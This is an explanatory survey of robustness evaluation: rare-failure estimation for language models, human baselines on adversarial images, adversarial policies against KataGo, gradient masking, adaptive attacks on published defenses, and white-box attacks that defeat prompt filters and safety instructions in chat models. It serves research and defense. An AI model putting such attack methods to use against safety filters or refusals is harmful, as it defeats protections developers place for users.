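### Estimating how often failures happen

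At a million uses a day, a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per use happens about ten times a day, and one with a probability of 10⁻⁹ happens about once in three years. A worst-case search that finds both gives the same result for each. Researchers have recently tried, mostly with language models, to estimate these probabilities without running millions of tests.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

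To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they used a technique called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this altered model, and corrected for the change:

estimated probability = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of sampled answers, p(xᵢ) is the probability of answer xᵢ under the real model, q(xᵢ) is its probability under the altered one, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the real model. Each counts as 0.001 of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or 10⁻⁴. Sampling the real model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from direct sampling, but the method requires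 access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the effects of safety training itself to estimate how often a model fails when failures are rare. Their main example is a model given extra training to write code that compares secret passwords safely. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples typically contain no failures, which shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.15%. That isn't enough to tell whether the extra training helped.

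The researchers calculated how the training had changed the probability of each next word, then reversed that change and kept going in the same direction until failures became common. When they had gone past the untrained model by 4.5 times the size of the original change, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. They used the word probabilities in those failing answers to work out how quickly the failure rate drops on the way back, and extended that trend to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled answers, the method worked for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁵. It assumes that a trend measured where failures are common still holds where they are rare.

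In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged. They pause partly written answers and give more of the sampling budget to those that seem headed for a failure.

These methods estimate the chance of a bad output for a given request. But a deployed model receives many different requests, and most of the risk may come from a few of them. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each of a few hundred requests would produce a harmful answer. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable scale and extended it to predict the highest probability among many more requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

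Estimates for very rare inputs can be badly wrong. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied small models and inputs that trigger a particular output with probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search for such inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero, whereas a method that uses the model's internal activations tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimates may be preferable when the failure would be catastrophic.

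Unlike a worst-case figure, a probability also depends on which inputs the system will receive. When Angell and colleagues had another language model reword a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, another open model, from about one in a million to 19%. The rewordings were not designed as attacks. A thorough enough worst-case search over all rewordings would have covered both versions, but the estimate for the original wording did not reveal the problem. Jones and colleagues assumed that future requests would resemble the ones they had tested, and noted that real adversaries may change their requests in response to the model.

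Tests of automated driving systems face the same difficulty. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies run these tests, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques but find them limited by the huge number of ways traffic scenes can vary. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) adds that such estimates often rest on simplified models of chance events, which can make the simulated traffic less realistic.

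An estimate can include attackers by specifying how common they are. *SCARCE* (2026) studies how likely a language model is to break its safety rules in a single exchange if a given fraction of its users are adversarial. This approach depends on the share of hostile inputs, which a worst-case figure leaves out and which someone has to estimate before the result applies to a real system.

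## Measuring how far machines are from human abilities

Comparing a model with people requires a human baseline, the score that people get on the same altered inputs. The other two purposes don't require one. A defended classifier that gets 74% of attacked images right is still far behind people if they get 99% of the same images right, but it has almost caught up if they get 75%. For this purpose, a defense succeeds if it narrows the gap between the two scores, because a model that recognized dogs the way people do should keep its answer whenever people keep theirs.

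The human baseline is hard to establish because an attack builds its images against one particular model. Testing a new defense therefore requires new images, which people may find easier or harder than the old ones. The gap between human and machine performance can even shrink because people do worse on the new images.

### Does robustness come with capability?

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues call robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". One of the two claims this combines is that a model can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail under attack, as the panda example showed.

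The other claim is that models don't become more robust just because they become more capable. This doesn't follow from the first claim. If every gain in ordinary accuracy also made models a little more robust, they could be fragile today and the problem would still go away by itself.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether more capable models also do better on robustness benchmarks. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results of 12 knowledge and reasoning tests into a single capability score, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models (about 71%). They then ranked the models by capability and by robustness and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

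For image models, the capability score was ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Across 63 models, it had a correlation of −41.8% with robustness to a gradient-based attack that could change each pixel by at most 8/255, so more accurate models tended to be somewhat less robust. But all 63 had gone through adversarial training, which often lowers clean accuracy, so the negative correlation may partly reflect how much accuracy each developer gave up for robustness. It is weak evidence about whether ordinary classifiers become more robust as they improve. By contrast, the capability score had a correlation of 97.9% with performance on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult.

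The language results also depended on the test. ANLI, a set of reasoning questions collected because they fooled the best models of the time, had an 81.5% correlation with capability. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and rewordings to an older language test, had a correlation of 65.5%, only slightly higher than the older test's 61.7%. A version with stronger attacks had a correlation of 45.8%.

Correlations were negative for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a chatbot to do what its developers trained it to refuse. They were −31.4% for prompts that people wrote, −42.8% for prompts that another language model refined, and −28.4% for strings of text found by following gradients.

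Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed sets of difficult inputs may track capability more closely than attacks that respond to the model. This fits the image results but fits the jailbreak results less well, because the jailbreak prompts came from an existing benchmark and had been built against other models. Another possible explanation is that the tests measure different abilities. A model does well on ANLI by understanding tricky sentences, but to resist a jailbreak it has to decline a request that it may understand perfectly well. A more capable model may also be better at carrying out that request.

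The second claim therefore held for some tests and failed for others. The chat models included Llama-3 70B and others of its generation, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the correlations may have changed. Nobody measured people's scores on the jailbreaks, so those results can't show how far the models were from human performance.

Robustness can improve with scale if developers train for it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers of many sizes on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Three of their best models scored 71.6%, 71.7% and 73.7% under attack, and 93.1%, 93.3% and 93.7% on clean images, so the two scores rose together among these models.

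Progress was slow, however. They estimated from their training runs that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. They also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, regardless of computing power.

### How people do on adversarial images

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment behind the 2019 guide's footnote about people with very little time to look. Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so the researchers attacked ten image classifiers at once, hoping the same changes would also fool people. To bring the classifiers closer to human vision, they blurred the edges of each picture, as the eye does.

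Each of 38 people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, each followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The attack changed pixels by up to 32/255, four times the usual bound and enough to notice.

Most people did worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals (29 out of 35 people for cats and dogs, 19 out of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 21 out of 32 for broccoli and cabbage). Visible noise alone could explain that, so the researchers also tried turning each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. Most people still did worse when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down (22, 16 and 23 people respectively).

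The best evidence came from pictures for which both answer choices were wrong, such as an airplane that the attack had pushed toward "dog". In all three groups, people chose the attacker's answer more often than chance. So the perturbations steered people toward a particular answer as well as making the pictures harder to see.

People with no time limit generally weren't fooled. Elsayed and colleagues gave two possible explanations. With more time, the brain can send information back to earlier stages of processing, which may make people more robust. Or people may still be very vulnerable, but to attacks that researchers can't find by attacking classifiers without this feedback. The two explanations have very different implications for comparing machines with people, and the experiment could not distinguish between them. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) again reported an effect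 on people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that people can also struggle when they have more time. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR10 images after an attack that changed each pixel by up to 8/255. Three members of the research team labelled these 2,629 images, and then the clean versions. On average, they got about 64% of the attacked images right, 25% below their accuracy on the clean ones. Assuming they would get the other 7,371 attacked images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, compared with 73.7% for the model. The human figure is close to the ceiling the researchers had predicted for models, which suggests that the ceiling is largely due to the images.

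Three people from one laboratory are a very small sample, and the 90.5% is an upper estimate because they never labelled the images that the model got right. Even with more volunteers, the comparison would be uneven because the model faced something close to its own worst case, while people saw images designed to fool the model. As Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, the human score doesn't show how people would do if an attacker targeted them.

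The human baseline may also fall as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and others, which found that images built to attack robust networks fool people more easily. Changes that look like faint noise to a person can make an ordinary network fail. Much of that noise doesn't affect a robust network, so the attack presumably has to add something that looks like part of another object.

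### When people disagree about the label

Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer showed their original class. They counted an image as valid if at least two of four labellers (three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Those answers seem to be poor evidence of a gap between machines and people.

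Without the 727 disputed images, the model's score rises to 79.5% and people's to 96.5%. People's score was bound to rise, because the researchers had removed images that people mostly got wrong. The gap is about 17 points with or without these images, so including them made the model look further from perfect but hardly changed how far it was from people.

People can notice that an image has been altered without being misled by the change. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people correctly identified over 80% of altered images as altered when the changes reached 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' test used the same bound, and most of its images kept their original label.

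In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), online workers agreed with 22% of the labels that a network gave to attacked photographs. A photograph can show several objects, so some of these labels may have been reasonable for the original picture too, and the workers' agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the attack fooled them.

To settle such cases, Elsayed and colleagues used the original photograph's label as the correct one, assuming that their changes were too small to alter what the picture showed. If people's answers defined the correct label, people would score 100% by definition, and, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, nobody could ever build an adversarial example for a person. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, also wanted to judge errors against correct behavior rather than human perception. People fall for optical illusions, and he hoped for machines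 that would be harder to fool.

This works well for a question like whether a number is prime, which has a right answer whatever people think. But an altered photograph no longer records a real scene, and if people with plenty of time still disagree about what it shows, it may not have one correct label. An evaluator can leave such images out or report them separately. Scoring them against the original label treats failing to recognize what is there the same as recognizing what the attack put there.

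### Superhuman Go programs

Go avoids this problem because the rules determine who has won. It is also a favorable test case for the idea that more capable systems are more robust, since the best programs are much stronger than any person and learn by playing against an opponent.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker could see how KataGo's network responded to any position, but not the network's parameters. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough to beat the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still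 won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

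In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a definition. They imagine that an all-knowing observer can hand some of a system's decisions to a person of ordinary skill at any point. The system is "human-robust" if the observer could never find a point where that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. A system can therefore fall short by making mistakes that a person would have avoided, even if it is better on average. KataGo does not meet this definition because an amateur can escape the trap virtually every time, by capturing the attacker's small group inside the ring first.

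Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which was to start a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. This worked against the original attacker, but further training produced new attackers that won. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighboring areas, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

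The table gives the share of games won by an attacker trained against each program.

| Program attacked | 4,096 positions per move | 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023, ring positions in training | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, the same repair | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, the same repair | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and retraining | 59% | 42% |
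| Transformer program | – | 78% |

These figures show that every repair left a weakness that a new attacker could exploit. They aren't a fair comparison of KataGo's robustness from year to year, because the attackers had different amounts of training. Most of the attacks still used rings, with variations that hardly matter to a human player. A different attack led the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

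The repairs did make some attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the version retrained for nine rounds when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a better result by mixing the two types of network. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network lowered the attack's chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. But those games came from an existing attacker, so the result doesn't show how the mixed network would do against one trained to beat it. Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against a fixed attack is relatively easy. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator, still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

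### Different from people, or worse?

A machine can fail differently from people without being worse than them. In ordinary games, KataGo is still much stronger than the amateurs who can spot the ring attack. People have weaknesses too, but most of these tests measure only the machine's. A fairer comparison would include attacks designed for people with as much access to their brains as a white-box attacker has to a network, but nobody can build such attacks.

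This is a good objection to treating the gap as an overall ranking, but unfamiliar failures are harder to foresee, even if they are no more common. Someone who supervises a new employee knows roughly which mistakes to expect and can check for them. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their program found it. Tseng and colleagues defend their definition on similar grounds, arguing that a system adds no new vulnerabilities when it takes over a person's job if it fails only where people would fail too.

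People can make sense of some machine errors. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), people looked at adversarial images and guessed how a machine would label them. Their guesses reliably agreed with the machine's answers for many kinds of image, including handwritten digits, photographs and patterns resembling television static. The researchers doubted that this would work for the panda, where the attack makes tiny changes to every pixel. The participants also had the image in front of them, whereas a tester trying to foresee a failure has to know which input to worry about before an attacker has built it.

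Even a known weakness can be hard to remove. After Wang and colleagues published their attack, other players learned to beat several top Go programs with it. KataGo's developer began training against the attack in December 2022 and was still adding newly discovered versions of it in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker that beat the updated program.

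## Attacks that estimate the worst case

If an attack makes a model mislabel an altered image, the perturbation set for that image certainly contains an adversarial example. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The share of images that a model gets right under attack can therefore be higher than its true robust accuracy, but never lower. A certificate limits the figure from the other side. It is a proof that no input in the perturbation set changes the model's answer for a given test input, so every correctly labelled image with a certificate counts toward true robust accuracy. For any model and perturbation set,

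certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack.

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 images, has certificates for 40, and finds that 55 survive the best available attack. True robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. For the remaining 15 images that survive, nobody has found an adversarial example or proved that none exists. A stronger attack might lower the upper bound to 45%, and a better proof method might raise the lower bound to 43%.

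With a weak attack, the same evaluator might have reported 80%, which is still a valid upper limit but makes the defense look much better than it is. The error from a weak attack always favors the defense, and the people who choose the attack are often the ones who designed the defense. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues ask designers, once they start evaluating, to try as hard as possible to show that their own defense doesn't work.

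Running several attacks gives a tighter upper limit on worst-case accuracy if the evaluator combines the results image by image, as the guide recommends. Suppose that, out of 100 images, one attack breaks images 1 to 30 and another breaks images 21 to 45. Then 70 images withstand the first attack and 75 withstand the second, but only 55 withstand both.

Most published robustness figures are upper limits without a certificate. Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where possible. But in 2019, verifying even a modestly sized network was often infeasible, and the best uncertified defenses appeared far more robust than anything researchers could certify. A certificate also covers only the input it was computed for.

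### Projected gradient descent

The most widely used attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe an update that, for a limit on the change to each pixel, becomes

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

Here xᵢ is the altered image after i steps, y is the correct label, L is the loss and α is the step size. Despite the word "descent", this version moves toward a higher loss.

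The evaluator first chooses a loss that is high when the model is wrong. One option is the highest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the correct label. For example, if the model gives a picture of a cat a logit of 6.0 for "cat" and the highest wrong logit is 4.5 for "dog", the loss is −1.5. The attack succeeds when the loss rises above zero.

The search starts at a random point in the perturbation set. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100, the limit is 8 levels, the step size is 2, and the random start puts the pixel at 103. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering the pixel would increase the loss. If raising it would, the attack moves it to 105 and then 107. Another step up would take it to 109, outside the allowed range of 92 to 108, so the projection, "Proj", moves it back to 108. The attack changes all the pixels at once. It computes a new gradient after every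 step because the best direction can change.

After the last step, the evaluator checks the model's predicted label. If it is still correct, the attack restarts from another random point, because a search can get stuck where every small step lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. The image counts as a failure if any attempt succeeds.

Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more starting points have worked well, and that most white-box attacks need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps when perturbations are limited to 8/255, though one case required a million. They advise against using fewer steps to save computation, since few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

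### How gradient masking defeats the search

Projected gradient descent relies on the gradient just as the searcher in the example of 30 yes-or-no conditions relied on the count of matches. Gradient masking removes this signal but not the adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a developer who rounds a model's logits to very fine steps. The rounding hardly changes the model's answers or its mistakes. But the rounded function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and the attack stays at its starting point. An attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the outputs at two points far enough apart for the rounded outputs to differ.

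In their paper on adversarial risk, Uesato and colleagues turned this problem into a quantity:

obscurity to an attack = true adversarial risk − risk measured with that attack.

If a model can fail on 60 of 100 images and an attack finds failures on only 25, the model's obscurity to that attack is 35 percentage points. A defense can increase obscurity without removing any adversarial examples, and measured accuracy then rises just as it would if the model had become more robust. Nobody can compute obscurity exactly, because the true risk is unknown, but the extra failures a stronger attack finds give a lower bound.

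The researchers searched for such an attack with SPSA, a method that needs only the model's outputs. It shifts every pixel slightly up or down at random and records the loss, then does the same with the opposite shifts. The difference between the two losses gives a rough slope in that direction, and averaging over many random directions gives a usable substitute for the gradient. Because each comparison covers a small distance rather than a single point, flat spots and tiny bumps in the loss affect the result less.

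The table gives their results for five defenses, along with the limit on how much each pixel could change, on a 0 to 255 scale. The researchers reproduced the earlier attacks themselves, so the figures differ slightly from those first published.

| Defense | Images and limit | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression before classification | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% |
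| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | about 1% |
| A second network that cleans the image | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which adjusts the image to look more typical | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | about 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | 47% |

SPSA broke the JPEG defense, which has no usable gradient, and PixelDefend, whose long cleaning procedure makes the gradient vanish. To break the cleaning network, Uesato and colleagues needed only ordinary projected gradient descent, run on the cleaning network and the classifier as a single network. That defense had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers didn't know how it worked. Its inventors had also run what they called a white-box test, but they built the adversarial images against the classifier alone and then passed them through the cleaning network. This is a transfer attack, which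 can fail simply because the classifier alone differs from the combined system.

An image that fools the classifier at one size may not fool it at another, so the attack on random resizing followed the gradient of the average loss over many random sizes.

An adaptive attack may also need a new goal. PixelDefend proposed flagging any image to which a model of typical images assigns a low probability. With the threshold set to reject 1% of ordinary images, this caught 99.7% of standard adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues then added a second term to the loss to search for images that were both misclassified and probable under the model, and the detector caught none of the images they found.

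Adversarial training was the exception. The model kept 51% accuracy under SPSA alone, compared with 47% under projected gradient descent, and SPSA succeeded where projected gradient descent had failed on only 0.2% of images. These results are what we should expect from a defense that isn't hiding its gradients, though they aren't proof, since both attacks could miss the same adversarial examples.

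### Thirteen defenses in 2020

By 2020 most researchers had accepted the need for adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reported that the share of new defenses tested against them had risen from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether the evaluations had become reliable, they attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences. They got around all thirteen, reducing accuracy well below what the original papers had claimed, and found that most of the defenses added no robustness. They contacted the designers before publishing, and all but one group, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

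The k-Winners-Take-All defense masked gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the loss jumps between plateaus, and the gradient reflects only the plateau the image is on. The designers tested the defense with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, and claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version that also had adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, ran a 100-step attack, and cut accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done much better, so adding the defense made the model less robust.

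Another defense, The Odds are Odd, shows that a test can include an adaptive attack and still fail to find the worst case. The defense adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits shift too much. Its designers tested it with an attack that sought noise-resistant adversarial examples. But that attack still pushed the model toward extreme confidence in the wrong label, which the detector also picked up.

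Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture from another class and searched for a perturbation that would reproduce that picture's logits. The result could pass the detector because its logits resembled those of a normal picture. The designers had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. The new attack reduced the detection rate to 17%, and to zero when it also averaged over the noise.

These attacks used techniques that other researchers had already published. The original evaluations lacked an analysis of why each defense seemed to work, and many had reused an attack designed for an earlier defense. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They chose the defenses for variety, not at random, so the result is not an estimate of how many defenses fail in general.

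### Where image benchmarks stand

Designing a new attack for every entry in a public ranking is impractical, so RobustBench, the best-known ranking of robust image classifiers, uses a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent with different losses, one searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and one makes random changes and uses only the model's outputs.

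The four attacks were tested on 49 published results for non-random defenses. Each attack was also scored on its own, and they gave a lower accuracy than the published one in 21, 45, 39 and 17 cases respectively. The first two counts come from versions of projected gradient descent that differ only in their loss, so the choice of loss made a large difference.

The benchmark's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page reproduces, include a demonstration that tests the same model against several attacks on 50 images. The model labels 46 correctly before any attack. Plain projected gradient descent leaves 29 right (58%), the first AutoAttack method leaves 27 (54%), and the second breaks one more, leaving 26 (52%).

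A fixed set of attacks works only if the defenses don't interfere with it. RobustBench therefore generally accepts only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run a search while classifying. These rules exclude several of the defenses that Uesato and colleagues broke. RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks on its entries so that it can list the "best known robust accuracy", the lowest upper limit anyone has found.

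*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with all 186 adversarially trained models in four of its rankings. The table shows the most robust model in three of those rankings.

| Images | Limit per pixel | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
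| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the best model's 75.28% is a large improvement on the 47% that Uesato and colleagues measured in 2018 with the same limit. But attacks that change each pixel by at most 8 levels still break it on about a quarter of the test images. The ImageNet figure is for a limit half as large, so it doesn't mean that models are more robust on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100.

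The newest model in the rankings dates from 2024. The rankings don't show whether progress has stopped or people have only stopped submitting models.

All three leading models use a technique that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) introduced in *MeanSparse*. They also tested their CIFAR-10 model with 50 steps of ordinary projected gradient descent and measured 78.21% accuracy, about three points higher than under AutoAttack. This gap is small compared with the 50 points that k-Winners-Take-All lost, which suggests that the model's leading AutoAttack result is not mainly due to gradient masking. An attack designed specifically for this model could still lower its accuracy.

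### How to test an attack

The 2019 guide recommends several checks on the attack itself, based on relationships that must hold for any competent attack.

Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack more successful. If it does, the original search stopped too early, and the reported accuracy is too high. When Engstrom and colleagues raised the number of steps against adversarial logit pairing, the attack became more successful.

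A larger perturbation limit can only help the attacker, because it allows every change that a smaller limit does. With no limit, every attack should reach 100% success, since it could replace the image with a picture of something else. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can turn any image the same flat gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. An evaluation that reports higher accuracy at that limit must have missed the worst case. Tramèr and colleagues noticed this kind of warning sign in another of the thirteen defenses they studied. Its designers had allowed changes of 0.5 on handwritten digits, and their own attacks still hadn't reduced accuracy to zero.

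An attacker with full knowledge of the model should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs, since the first can always ignore the extra information. If an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds on images where the gradient attack fails, the defense is probably masking its gradients. The same applies if adding random noise produces adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

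Software can do some of this checking. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that an automatic check flagged 11 of 12 setups with known gradient masking. With only 12 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 64% to 100%.

All these checks test for signs that something has gone wrong, but an attack can pass them and still be too weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfy every item on their list.

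#### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct check is to give the attack a problem with a known solution. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) does this by changing the defended model slightly so that every test image has an adversarial example.

To test an attack, the evaluator starts with one image and creates two groups of altered copies, one well inside the perturbation limit and the other exactly at it. The evaluator then replaces only the last layer of the defended network with a new one trained to tell the groups apart, counting the original image as part of the inner group. If the new layer sorts all the copies correctly, every copy at the limit is an adversarial example, because it is an allowed input that gets a different label from the original. The evaluator runs the attack on this modified network and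 repeats the procedure for many images. The attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of them.

To check that the test is not too easy, the evaluators also try random guessing with about as many attempts as the attack makes. If guessing does nearly as well, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken eleven of the thirteen defenses. Against one of the remaining two, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, because a programming error let part of the network change its behavior during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test with a perfect score and cut the defense's accuracy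 from 60.15% to 1% or less.

The other defense tries to detect adversarial examples. Its designers tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. An attack that took the detector into account reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two poor evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of away from the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's errors. The test can't catch this flaw because the modified model is always right about the original image. In the other evaluation, random guessing already succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder.

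They also tested the stronger attacks that had broken the thirteen defenses. Four of these attacks failed the test, even though each had greatly lowered the accuracy of the defense it targeted. An attack that fails the test can therefore still be useful, but the accuracy that remains under it is poor evidence of robustness, and a better attack might lower that accuracy further.

#### A brute-force check for language models

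Carlini and colleagues needed a similar check for text in their 2023 study. The best attack they tried had made Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training, produce toxic words in at most 8% of cases, which could have meant that the safety training worked.

The researchers built their test cases with GPT-2, a small older model. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers took a short piece of text, tried every possible token sequence in front of it, or up to a million if there were too many to try, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", but if an opening bracket comes before the name, the next token may be a closing bracket. They used such rare tokens, which had a probability of about one in a million, as targets for the attack. Brute force had already found a sequence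 that produced each target, so every test case was known to have a solution.

The best attack solved 11.1% of the cases, or 30.6% when the researchers let it change ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed. The other attack solved 3.1%, or 9.5% with the extra tokens. Because GPT-2 is easier to attack than a model with safety training, these attacks were unlikely to do better on Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed against such models.

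### Fixed and randomized defenses for language models

Researchers later developed better attacks. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, used a white-box attack on three small open models, including a version of Vicuna. They gave each model 50 harmful requests and measured the share it still refused under attack. Without a defense, none of the models refused any of the requests.

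They then added four fixed defenses, such as screening the prompt or including extra safety instructions. The refusal rate was 0% for eleven of the twelve combinations of model and defense, and 2% for the other. They identified refusals by their wording, so a harmless answer that didn't refuse still counted as a failure. This could make the models look somewhat worse than they are.

For one model with a prompt filter, an attack with a limited number of steps succeeded 88.0% of the time when it targeted the whole defended system, but only 8.0% of the time when the researchers ignored the filter during the search. An evaluator who ignored the filter would have measured 92% robustness. Giving the full attack up to five times as many steps raised its success to 99.3%, so the shorter version would have failed the check on doubling the number of steps.

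Chen and colleagues point out that a result near 0% doesn't make these defenses useless in practice, because real attackers usually know less about the system.

The same attack seemed to do much worse against randomized defenses, which alter a request at random before the system judges it. One replaces tokens with random ones, another masks tokens, and a third changes individual characters. Measured robustness was between 62% and 88% across the three models.

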